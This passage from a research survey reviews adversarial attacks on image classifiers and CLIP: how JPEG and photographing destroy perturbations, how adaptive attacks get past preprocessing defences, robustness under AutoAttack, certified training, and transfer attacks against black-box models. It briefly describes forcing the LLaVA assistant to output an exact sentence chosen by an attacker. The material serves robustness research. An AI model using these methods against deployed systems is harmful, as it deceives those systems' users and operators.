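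In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested JPEG compression against FGSM on OverFeat, an early ImageNet network. At a nominal 1/255, the attack lowered accuracy from 58% to 23%, and JPEG at quality 75 brought it back to 48%. At 10/255, JPEG raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%. Adding JPEG's changes in shuffled positions lowered accuracy to 7%, so random damage doesn't explain the recovery. But they standardised the images before adding the perturbation, so their 1/255 may not equal one 8-bit pixel level. If it was much less than half a level, saving the image in any 8-bit format would have undone the attack.

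JPEG compression alone changes many pixel values by more than one level, so a compressed image may lie outside the L∞ ball around the original. A fair comparison requires a clean image compressed in the same way.

### Printing and photographing

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to measure how often a transformation undoes an attack. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the destruction rate is the share that the network classifies correctly again after the transformation. If an attack fools the network on 60 images and saving them as JPEGs restores the right label on 45, the destruction rate is 75%.

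They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone, and used printed QR codes to crop each picture automatically. The table gives destruction rates for randomly chosen images. Each setting started with 102 images, but they discarded some failed photographs.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
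| BIM | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, towards least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Adversarial images made with smaller budgets generally survived less well, and those from iterative attacks survived less well than those from FGSM at every budget. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which a camera destroys more easily. In a second test, they selected images for which the network assigned its wrong label a probability of at least 0.8. At 2/255, FGSM's destruction rate fell to 49.5%, while BIM's rose to 80.8%. At the other budgets too, FGSM images survived better than in the first test, and images from both iterative attacks survived worse.

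Photographing an image causes errors of its own, so a destruction rate below 100% doesn't mean that part of the attack survived. In the second test, the network classified 93.1% of the photographed least-likely-class images correctly at 2/255, compared with 92.2% of the photographed clean images, so the attack had no measurable effect after photographing. An attack at 1/255 that isn't designed to survive photographing would presumably do no better.

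Kurakin and colleagues also tested single transformations, but only at 16/255. Changes in brightness and contrast removed the adversarial effect from less than 5% of FGSM and BIM images, while blur, noise and JPEG compression removed it from up to 80 or 90% of images made by iterative attacks.

### Why fragility is a weak defence

If a developer tries to stop small attacks by compressing every image before classifying it, the attacker can include the compression in the gradient computation. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its exact gradient would be useless. The attacker can instead replace rounding with a smooth approximation, or can round as usual when computing the output and treat rounding as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient, as Lin and colleagues did for networks with low-precision activations.

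Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, measured the difference on Imagenette, which consists of ten easy ImageNet classes. They compressed the images strongly, using JPEG at quality 25, and ran the iterative attacks for ten steps of ε/4. The table gives accuracy at 2/255, their smallest budget, for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

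| Network and attack | No JPEG | JPEG, attacker ignores it | JPEG, attacker includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, FGSM | 92.3% | 99.4% | 90.8% |
| ResNet-50, I-FGSM | 11.1% | 99.4% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 13.0% | 99.4% | 44.5% |
| ViT, FGSM | 91.1% | 97.8% | 87.2% |
| ViT, I-FGSM | 15.8% | 97.5% | 27.8% |
| ViT, PGD | 17.6% | 98.0% | 30.4% |

JPEG compression looks like an almost complete defence when the attacker ignores it. When the attacker includes it in the attack, accuracy falls by more than half under both iterative attacks, and FGSM is slightly more effective than it was without JPEG. At 8/255, including the compression lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy under I-FGSM from 98.5% to 21.0%.

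Lighter compression protects less, even against an attacker who ignores it. Under I-FGSM at 2/255, the ResNet-50 kept 71.8% accuracy at JPEG quality 95 and 99.1% at quality 75. ELIC, a neural compression method, protected the model better than JPEG. When the attacker included ELIC in the attack, accuracy was 78.5% at 2/255 but only 29.3% at 8/255.

Räber and colleagues report one apparent exception. When they compressed each image with JPEG five times in a row, the ResNet-50 kept more than 90% accuracy at 8/255, even though the attacker's gradient passed through all five rounds. But each round adds another approximation to the gradient, so the attack may have failed because its gradient was too inaccurate. They tried only gradient-based attacks, which can't rule this out.

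## What the attacks do to models they can read directly

At a budget of 1/255, a good white-box attack makes undefended CLIP mislabel nearly every image. Models trained to resist such attacks keep about a third to four fifths of their clean accuracy. Some published accuracies under attack are far too high because the attack failed.

### Undefended models

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) lists results at 1/255 for ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that splits each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. These baseline figures come from the 2024 paper on text-guided attention. The first row is the average over all 15 datasets.

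| Data | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 datasets | 64.77% | 5.14% | 2.45% | 0.09% |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) | 97.04% | 26.11% | 10.59% | 0.03% |
| Caltech101 | 85.34% | 19.88% | 13.50% | 0.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.06% | 2.42% | 0.36% | 0.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.26% | 0.88% | 0.21% | 0.02% |
| PCAM (lymph node tissue) | 52.09% | 0.11% | 0.07% | 0.22% |

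CW is an attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares scores instead of probabilities. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss built from score differences. The third looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients.

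On ImageNet, Xing and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy at 59.7% on clean images and 1.2% under ten-step PGD at 1/255. They also fine-tuned CLIP on clean Tiny ImageNet images, which makes it more like an ordinary classifier trained for one task. Its accuracy on that dataset was 77.1% on clean images and 2.2% under the same attack. The nearest comparison for conventional ImageNet classifiers uses a larger budget. PGD at about 2.6/255 reduced the accuracy of the three networks Pestana and colleagues tested to less than 1%. Under the best possible attack, their accuracy at 1/255 would be at least as high as at 2.6/255, and it could be much higher.

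PCAM, the only medical dataset among the 15, is a poor guide to how vulnerable medical classifiers are. The task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains cancer, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy, and CLIP gets only 52% on clean images. The attack clearly controls the output, since it pushes accuracy far below guessing, but a classifier that had learned the task might be easier or harder to fool.

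### How a weak attack flatters a model

In the STL-10 row, undefended CLIP resisted one-level changes on a quarter of the images under PGD with 100 steps, but AutoAttack fooled it on practically all of them. Testing with PGD alone would therefore overstate the model's robustness.

Too few steps can't explain this. Xing and colleagues used ten steps and left only 11.0% on STL-10. On the 14 datasets both papers cover, the average is 3.0% after their ten steps and 5.4% after the 100 steps in the table. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, such as how they prepare the images, but a longer attack on the same kind of model shouldn't do worse.

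One possible cause is a saturated loss, which may also be why BIM stalled on Inception v3. With two classes and the correct one's score ahead by 20, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to either score is only about 2 × 10^−9 in magnitude, and rounding can erase or distort numbers this small. Multiplying every score by ten turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 20, which shrinks the gradient and makes the model look more robust without changing any predicted label.

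An attacker can avoid this by maximising the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the true class. The derivatives with respect to those two scores are 1 and −1, however large the gap between them.

The CLIP results partly fit this explanation. The images that survive PGD are concentrated in STL-10 and the two Caltech datasets, where the classes are easy to tell apart and CLIP is presumably very confident. The CW loss also reduced accuracy on STL-10 from 26.1% to 10.6%. But Xing and colleagues found the CW loss slightly weaker than cross-entropy, with an average accuracy of 3.5% against 2.7%. Naghavian and Tavassolipour also used a step as large as the whole budget, which can make an attack jump back and forth between the same images. They don't investigate the gap between PGD and AutoAttack, so its cause is unknown.

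*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Its attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. At a budget of about 8/255, five of the seven kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

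Some of these defences put an operation without a useful derivative in front of the classifier. As with rounding, the attacker can get around this by approximating the operation only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They found that using the approximation in the forward pass as well was far less effective or didn't work at all.

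Other defences change the image at random before classifying it. A gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws before each step. A few defences run the image through a long optimisation loop first. Differentiating through the loop multiplies many derivatives, and the product can become tiny or enormous. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

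Too few iterations can also make a model look more robust than it is, even when its gradients aren't hidden. *Robust CLIP* describes an attack designed to make LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP to process images and answers in text, produce an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. With 10,000 iterations at 2/255, the attack succeeded on all 25 images for each of six sentences. It was much less successful with 500 iterations, although that would be a very long run for an attack that only needs to cause a wrong label. The same paper ran its attacks on image captioning first in 16-bit and then in 32-bit arithmetic, because the higher precision made them stronger.

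### Checks for a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, and each rests on a comparison whose outcome a tester knows in advance.

| Comparison | Result if the attack works | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | PGD leaves lower accuracy | PGD can correct its direction |
| White-box and black-box attacks | The white-box attack leaves lower accuracy | It has all the same information and more |
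| PGD and 100,000 random points in the ball | Random points fool the model only on images where PGD also does | The gradient should beat chance |
| Small and large budgets | Accuracy keeps falling as ε grows | The larger ball contains the smaller one |
| No limit on the change | Accuracy reaches zero | The attacker can replace the picture entirely |

A budget of 128 levels, rather than an unlimited one, is enough for the last comparison, because it can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic network gives that grey picture a single label, so it can be right for only one class. If accuracy on a balanced set of ten classes is still above 10% at that budget, the attack has failed.

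CLIP's accuracy under the 100-step PGD falls slowly as ε grows. Even without AutoAttack for comparison, this was a sign that something was wrong. Naghavian and Tavassolipour report 26.1% on STL-10 at 1/255 and an average of 20.4% over 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, so accuracy at the two larger budgets must have averaged about 17.5%. Xing and colleagues' attack left 0.2% on the same dataset at 4/255. *Robust CLIP* reports 0.0% already at 2/255 for a larger CLIP, using AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

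None of these comparisons proves that an attack found every adversarial example. A tester should also add restarts and change the loss, since a score-based loss may still work where cross-entropy saturates. Running AutoAttack covers the change of loss and adds a gradient-free search, but it is a fixed set of attacks. If a defence transforms the image in an unusual way, the tester has to build that transformation into the attack, and no standard package does this automatically for every defence.

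### Adversarially trained ImageNet networks

Adversarial training is the most dependable defence that has no proof of robustness. For each batch of training images, the developer attacks the current network, then adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The network gradually stops relying on patterns that a small change can reverse, but it usually loses some accuracy on clean images.

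Running a multi-step attack for every batch takes a lot of computation. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used a faster method, free adversarial training, on 36 network architectures. This method repeats each batch four times. Each pass gives gradients for both the weights and the image, so every repeat improves the network and advances the attack. The training budget was two levels, and each step moved a pixel value by 0.6 levels.

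Awad and colleagues then ran a 20-step attack on 50,000 ImageNet images at budgets of one to five levels. Five of the 36 networks give an idea of the range:

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 8.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 68.6% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| NASNet-Large | 63.5% | 50.9% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 72.4% | 54.7% | 36.6% | 6.7% |
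| ViT-Tiny/32 | 50.1% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 2.8% |

At a budget of 1/255, the attack made ResNet-50 misclassify 25% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Across all 36 networks, the success rate ranged from about 20% to 32%. Undefended CLIP lost 98% of its correct answers on ImageNet under ten steps of PGD.

The ranking of the networks depends on the budget. ViT-Large/16 beats NASNet-Large by 3.7 points at 1/255 but trails it by 1.7 points at 2/255 and 6.1 points at 5/255. A developer who expects only the smallest changes would choose ViT-Large/16, but testing at 5/255 would lead them to reject it.

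The true robust accuracies are probably somewhat lower than these figures. Awad and colleagues call their attack PGD, but it starts from the original image and uses a step size that they say is generally ε/T, so it is effectively I-FGSM and has the same limited reach. They did not run AutoAttack.

Awad and colleagues found that eight of the larger adversarially trained networks were between 8 and 18 percentage points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same architectures on a sample of 2,000 clean images. The gap was smallest for EfficientNet-B7 and largest for NASNet-Large. Adversarial training may not explain the whole gap, because the ordinary versions came already trained from TensorFlow's collection and their developers may have trained them differently in other respects.

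### Fine-tuned CLIP

Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same idea to an already trained CLIP. Naghavian and Tavassolipour compare several methods, all fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with two-step PGD and tested at 1/255. PMG-AFT adds terms that keep the model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP. CAW, their own method, multiplies part of the loss by one minus the probability of the true class. For an attacked image, that part is multiplied by 0.1 if the true class has a probability of 0.9, and by 0.8 if the probability is 0.2, so training concentrates on images that the attack fools or nearly fools.

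| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 44.2% | 28.9% | 27.2% |
| FARE | 60.4% | 18.8% | 20.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 47.3% | 33.2% | 31.6% |
| CAW | 53.8% | 34.9% | 33.5% |

The accuracy of TeCoA, PMG-AFT and CAW is less than two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Their results therefore don't seem to depend on a weak attack, which is good evidence that the fine-tuning works. But the best of these models misclassifies about two thirds of the images.

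The averages need some care because some of the reported accuracies are inconsistent. FARE has higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack includes two stronger forms of PGD, so one of the two figures is probably wrong or comes from a different set-up. On DTD, a dataset of textures, TeCoA's accuracy is 13.8% on clean images and 17.5% under attack, but robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. The clean figure is more likely to be wrong, since Xing and colleagues measured 25.2% for their own TeCoA model on clean DTD images.

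A model can also look robust on some datasets because its answers depend little on the image. On PCAM, TeCoA gets 49.0% of clean images right and 47.4% of attacked ones. A program that always answered "no cancer" would score about 50% on both, which would make it perfectly robust but useless. FARE scores 10.2% on attacked PCAM images. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, is similar, with 17.1% clean accuracy for TeCoA and 12.1% under attack. These two datasets account for about a third of TeCoA's ten-point lead over FARE under PGD, although TeCoA does poorly on both even without an attack.

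Better training data and a larger model appear to matter more than the differences between these methods. *Robust CLIP* fine-tuned the larger ViT-L/14 on full ImageNet, with ten PGD steps instead of two. Its FARE model, trained at 2/255, averaged 43.1% accuracy on 13 datasets at 2/255, compared with 20.3% at 1/255 in the table. The two lists of datasets only partly overlap, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

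### Defences that act when the image arrives

Instead of fine-tuning the model, a user can alter each incoming image. Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack does this with PGD. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which it compares with the embeddings of the class names. The counterattack takes two PGD steps, within a budget of 4/255, to move the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started.

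Xing and colleagues found that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, an effect they call "false stability". The defence relies on this effect, so it first adds noise and measures the shift. If the embedding moves by at least 20% of its own length, the image is probably clean and the counterattack stops.

Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, the counterattack raised CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 61.5% to 59.8%. Clean accuracy fell further on ImageNet, from 59.7% to 49.4%. Random noise of up to four levels, without the counterattack, gave 3.9% accuracy under attack. Averaging the predictions for nine flipped and cropped copies of each image gave 33.3%, though this varied considerably between runs.

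A robust accuracy of 39.2% would be higher than that of every fine-tuned model in the same tests, but the comparison isn't fair because the attacker knew CLIP's weights and gradients but not that the user would alter the image. In Räber and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression looked even stronger until the attacker accounted for it.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge this and outline an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the defence in question. The attacker approximates the counterattack by a single step:

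φ(x) ≈ x + δ₀ + η · ∇‖f(x + δ₀) − f(x)‖

Here f is CLIP's image encoder, δ₀ is random noise, η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to the noise. The attacker looks for the image that maximises the loss after φ is applied. Because δ₀ is random, averaging over several draws would probably help the attacker. Xing and colleagues give the formula but no accuracy under this attack, so the 39.2% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They also note that adaptive attacks have circumvented earlier defences of this kind.

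### Certified accuracy

A better attack could lower every accuracy reported so far. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program has proved that the network gives the correct label everywhere in the L∞ ball. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A proof at 1/255 covers every 8-bit image within one level of the original and all the fractional values in between.

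The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of values that each part of the network can produce. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) illustrates it with a tiny network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2. The ReLU's output then lies between 0 and 2, and so does the final result, which means it can never be negative. For a classifier, IBP computes the range of the true class's score minus each rival's score, and certifies the image if every difference is always positive.

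IBP often fails to certify images that are robust. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the true class leads its rival by 1 plus the first output minus the second. The outputs cancel, so the lead is always 1. IBP treats the two outputs as independent and computes a range from −1 to 3, so it can't certify the image. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

More precise programs split the problem into smaller cases and solve each one, but their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. To make networks easier to verify, researchers therefore use certified training, which lowers an estimate of the worst-case loss based partly on IBP's bounds. One such method, MTL-IBP, mixes the loss that PGD finds, which underestimates the worst case, with the loss that IBP computes, which overestimates it.

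These difficulties explain why researchers use a budget of only 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy in CTBench fell from 64.4% at 2/255 to 35.4% at 8/255. With 200 classes and four times as many pixels, certified accuracy at a large budget would be too low for useful comparisons. Several methods published since 2020 have results at 1/255, so researchers can compare new methods with them.

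CTBench reimplemented the main methods and retuned them under the same conditions. Its results for Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 include these:

| Training method | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 46.8% | about 0% | 33.2% |
| IBP | 26.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 28.4% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| SABR | 30.6% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 27.7% | 28.5% |

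For MTL-IBP, the true robust accuracy lies between 27.7% and 28.5%, so no future attack could lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.8 points. For PGD training, the true figure could be anywhere up to 33.2%. The entry of about 0% comes from a test in which Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it certified none of them. This doesn't mean that an attacker can fool the network on every image. Ten images are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

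The 33.2% comes from AutoAttack, and adversarial training of this kind has held up well against later attacks, so the PGD-trained network is probably more robust than the MTL-IBP one. It is also clearly more accurate on clean images, within 1.2 points of an ordinary network's 48.0%. A developer who chooses MTL-IBP gives up about 11 points of clean accuracy to get a proof.

Tuning can make a method look better or worse than it is. In earlier papers, CROWN-IBP had a certified accuracy of 17.9% on Tiny ImageNet and the newer SABR had 20.5%. CTBench tuned both with the same care and measured 22.1% for CROWN-IBP and 21.0% for SABR, which reverses their order. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.7%, but its clean accuracy fell from 37.6% to 36.0%, so the change is less clearly an improvement.

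Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods by one such pair of numbers. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and CTBench often chose settings that favoured certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched automatically for the best certified accuracy each method can reach at every level of clean accuracy. They found many combinations that beat earlier results on both measures, and conclude that recent methods have improved less on older ones than their papers claimed, especially at larger budgets. No method was best throughout, but SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where the guarantees were stronger.

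## What happens when the altered image is given to a different model

An attacker who can't read a model's gradients can compute the altered image on another model and try it on the target. This often works at 16/255, but the success rate is usually much lower at smaller budgets. Most studies test nothing below 4/255, so there is little evidence of how well it works at 1/255.

### The procedure

The attacker first needs a substitute model. For common tasks, they can download a pretrained network. Otherwise, they can train their own using labels that the target returns, as Papernot and colleagues did in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Kurakin and colleagues credit them with demonstrating such attacks in realistic scenarios.

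The attacker then runs FGSM, BIM or PGD on the substitute as in a white-box attack, saves the finished image, and gives it to the target unchanged. Every gradient comes from the substitute, so nothing in the attack corrects a step that raises the substitute's loss but lowers the target's.

Before sending an image, the attacker can check whether it fools the substitute model. An attacker who needs only one working image from a large collection can send just the images that pass, but one who has to alter a particular photograph can't choose among images. Their chances of success differ, and researchers measure them separately.

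### Transfer rate and plain error rate

The transfer rate describes the attacker who checks first:

transfer rate = images that fool the substitute and that the target also misclassifies / images that fool the substitute

An altered image fools the substitute if the substitute classified the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. The plain error rate is the share of all altered images that the target misclassifies, including those that never fooled the substitute and those whose originals the target also misclassifies. It describes an attacker who sends the target every altered image.

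The transfer rate can also include images that the target model gets wrong without any attack, because Kurakin and colleagues required only the substitute model to classify the original correctly. If a target misclassifies 8% of the clean images that the substitute gets right, an attack with no effect on the target would still have a transfer rate of about 8%. This hardly matters when the rate is 56%, but at a small budget it could account for the entire result.

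Other researchers count differently. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, started from images that the substitute classified correctly and kept those on which the attack failed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used only ImageNet images that all their target models classified correctly, which excludes errors the models make without an attack. For CIFAR-10 they attacked every test image.

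### Four Inception networks at 16/255

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between four ImageNet networks, labelled A to D. A and B are Inception v3 networks trained from different random starting weights. C is an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and D is the larger Inception v4. For each attack, they used one network to alter 1,000 randomly chosen test images, then classified the altered images with all four.

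The table gives the results at a budget of 16/255, with A as the substitute and B as the target. The last two rows are estimates that assume the attack corrected none of A's mistakes and each network misclassified 22% of the clean images, in line with the accuracy of about 78% that the paper reports for Inception v3.

| Measure | FGSM | BIM | Iterative, towards least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
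| Error rate on A itself | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Transfer rate from A to B | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Plain error rate on B | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Plain error rate minus clean errors | 30 points | 29 points | 10 points |
| Images per 1,000 that fool A and that B gets wrong | about 240 | about 260 | about 100 |

FGSM's transfer rate is ten points higher than BIM's, but their plain error rates are almost equal, and BIM may even produce slightly more images that both networks get wrong. The two measures differ because the transfer rate counts only images that fool A, about 430 for FGSM and 560 for BIM. A single step couldn't turn the extra 130 on A, so they are probably harder to turn on B as well. If BIM did exactly as well as FGSM on the first 430, only about 17 of the extra 130 would have transferred, so the extra images would add to BIM's successes but lower its transfer rate.

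The two attacks usually differed more than they did on this pair of networks. Averaged over all 12 pairs, the transfer rate is 54% for FGSM and 39% for BIM, a lead of 15 points for FGSM. Its lead is only 5 points in the plain error rate, at 51% to 46%.

FGSM's advantage is larger under the top-5 measure, which counts an error only if the true class is not among the model's five most probable classes. From A to B, the top-5 transfer rate is 50% for FGSM and 15% for BIM, while the plain error rates are 28% for FGSM and 17% for BIM. BIM often pushes the true class out of first place on the target model without pushing it out of the top five.

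Kurakin and colleagues conclude that single-step attacks are the best choice against a model the attacker can't inspect. Their figures support this for an attacker who checks images on the substitute model first, or who needs the true class to fall well down the target model's ranking. The choice between FGSM and BIM matters much less to an attacker who only wants as many wrong labels as possible.

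The attack on the least likely class did worst by every measure. It fooled A on practically every image, but B's error rate was only about ten points above what it would have been on clean images. The 13% transfer rate from A to B overstates the attack's success, because it counts any wrong label on B, not just the class the attacker wanted, and must include some errors that B would also make on clean images. The same attack transferred from A to D at 9%, which suggests that the share of clean errors in that pairing is no higher than 9%, but does not show how much of the 13% from A to B the attack caused.

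### How transfer changes with the budget

Kurakin and colleagues found that the transfer rate between two Inception v3 networks rose with the budget for all three attacks. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the number of images that fooled the substitute grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%, so success against the substitute is a poor guide to how well an attack transfers. If the two networks were A and B, the transfer rates at 8/255 were at most about 47% for FGSM, 39% for BIM and 11% for the least-likely-class attack.

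*Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) plots results for several attacks designed to transfer well, at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The paper's own method did best at every budget. Against defended models, its lead over the strongest rival was largest at high budgets such as 16/255 and 32/255, where it was about ten points.

According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), researchers used to test transfer mainly at 16/255 but have moved to 8/255 and even 4/255, because 16/255 is now relatively easy for strong attacks. The paper treats 4/255 as the challenging setting, which is still four times a budget of 1/255.

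The table below shows results for attacks without the additions that researchers use to strengthen transfer. The figure at 15/255 is the average of results for 20 pairs of networks in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018). Dong and colleagues report accuracy, which the table converts to the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified after the attack.

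| Budget | Study | Substitute and targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 to six other networks | FGSM 30.5%, I-FGSM 43.1% |
| 8/255 | Li and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ten other networks | I-FGSM 27.7% |
| 8/255 | Dong and colleagues | CIFAR-10, defended network to undefended ResNet-56 | FGSM 21%, BIM 24% |
| 15/255 | *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* | ImageNet, five networks | FGSM 39.5% |
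| 16/255 | Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet, four Inception networks | Transfer rate: FGSM 54%, BIM 39% |
| About 26/255 to 77/255 | Su and colleagues | ImageNet, 18 networks | I-FGSM transfers better as the budget grows |

The budgets in the last row assume pixel values from 0 to 1. No study in the table lists a transfer result below 4/255.

Only comparisons within one study, with the same models and images, isolate the effect of the budget. I-FGSM succeeds more often at 4/255 in the first row than at 8/255 in the second, but the first row uses small CIFAR-10 images and the second uses ImageNet. The success measures also differ, and some of the CIFAR-10 successes may be images the model misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

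Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. At 4/255, Li and colleagues' I-FGSM images succeeded against a ResNeXt 58.0% of the time but against a PyramidNet only 12.7%. On ImageNet at 8/255, success ranged from 12.8% to 39.2%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't tell in advance which of these rates applies.

Altered images often transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. In the tests at 15/255, FGSM images from a ResNet-152 fooled a VGG-13 43.3% of the time, but images from the VGG-13 fooled the ResNet-152 only 16.0% of the time. But when Su and colleagues tested all 306 pairings of 18 networks, images from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best. The two studies used different versions of VGG and different ways of counting, so we can't tell from them which network makes the best substitute.

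### One step or many

Su and colleagues found that FGSM transfers at least as well as I-FGSM in untargeted attacks, and that I-FGSM transfers better with fewer iterations. Kurakin and colleagues' transfer rates agree with this. Both studies used ImageNet and large budgets.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the iterative attacks usually transferred better than FGSM. At 4/255, I-FGSM beat FGSM by more than 12 points on average in Li and colleagues' tests, although FGSM was slightly better against the PyramidNet. At 8/255, Dong and colleagues found that BIM left accuracy 0.8 to 3.9 points lower than FGSM did on all eight models they tested. Iteration may work better with smaller budgets or with smaller images, but these studies don't separate the two effects.

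None of these papers compares I-FGSM, BIM and PGD with one another. Dong and colleagues left out PGD because they considered it very similar to BIM. Comparing results across papers is no substitute, because these papers also use the attack names inconsistently. Su and colleagues ran I-FGSM with a step size of ε/T, while Li and colleagues' version took 20 steps of one level each at a budget of four levels, which makes it BIM with extra iterations.

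At a budget of one level, a fair comparison of how well the attacks transfer would also have to match the size of their changes. BIM with one-level steps can change the image more than the other two, and if it transferred better, the larger change might be the only reason.

### Why transfer tests say little about robustness

Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much white-box and transferred attacks can differ. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack worked. They computed the transferred images on a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. When the TRADES network was the target, they computed them on PGD-AT, another adversarially trained network.

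| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255, white-box BIM | Accuracy at 8/255, transferred BIM | Median budget needed, white-box | Median budget needed, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | about 0.5 levels | about 12.5 levels |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | about 7.7 levels | about 14.0 levels |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | about 9.4 levels | about 17.6 levels |

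For the undefended network, a white-box attack on the median image needs about half a level, while the transferred attack needs about 12.5 levels, roughly 25 times as much. The white-box figure is based on a rounded value of 0.002 on a 0 to 1 scale, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 33. A one-level budget is enough for the white-box attack on more than half of the images, but is far less than this transferred attack typically needs.

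These figures also give a loose upper limit on how much a transferred attack could lower accuracy at 1/255. If an image must be changed by more than eight levels to fool the model, it must also be changed by more than one. The transferred BIM attack left 70.3% accuracy at 8/255, so it would leave at least that much at 1/255. The fall from the clean accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 22.3 points.

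The third and fourth columns show why testing a model only by transfer can mislead. Under the white-box attack at 8/255, the undefended network got every image wrong, while PGD-AT kept 48.3% accuracy. Under the transferred attack, the two were equally accurate, so a tester who ran only that attack would conclude that the undefended network was as robust as the defended one.

This result depends partly on the substitute. Dong and colleagues chose defended substitutes because images made on the other models rarely fooled the defended targets. Those substitutes may have worked less well against undefended targets. Li and colleagues used an undefended substitute and fooled other CIFAR-10 networks 43.1% of the time on average with half the budget, and their own method for strengthening transfer fooled them far more often. A low transfer rate from one substitute is therefore weak evidence that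 a target is safe from images made on others.

### Targeted attacks and commercial multimodal models

Targeted attacks transfer much less often than untargeted ones, because the second model has to make the specific mistake the attacker chose. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) used each of several attacks on Inception v3 to make 1,000 altered images, then tested the images on four other networks. Most of the targeted attacks transferred less than 0.5% of the time. The paper also found that larger changes transferred better.

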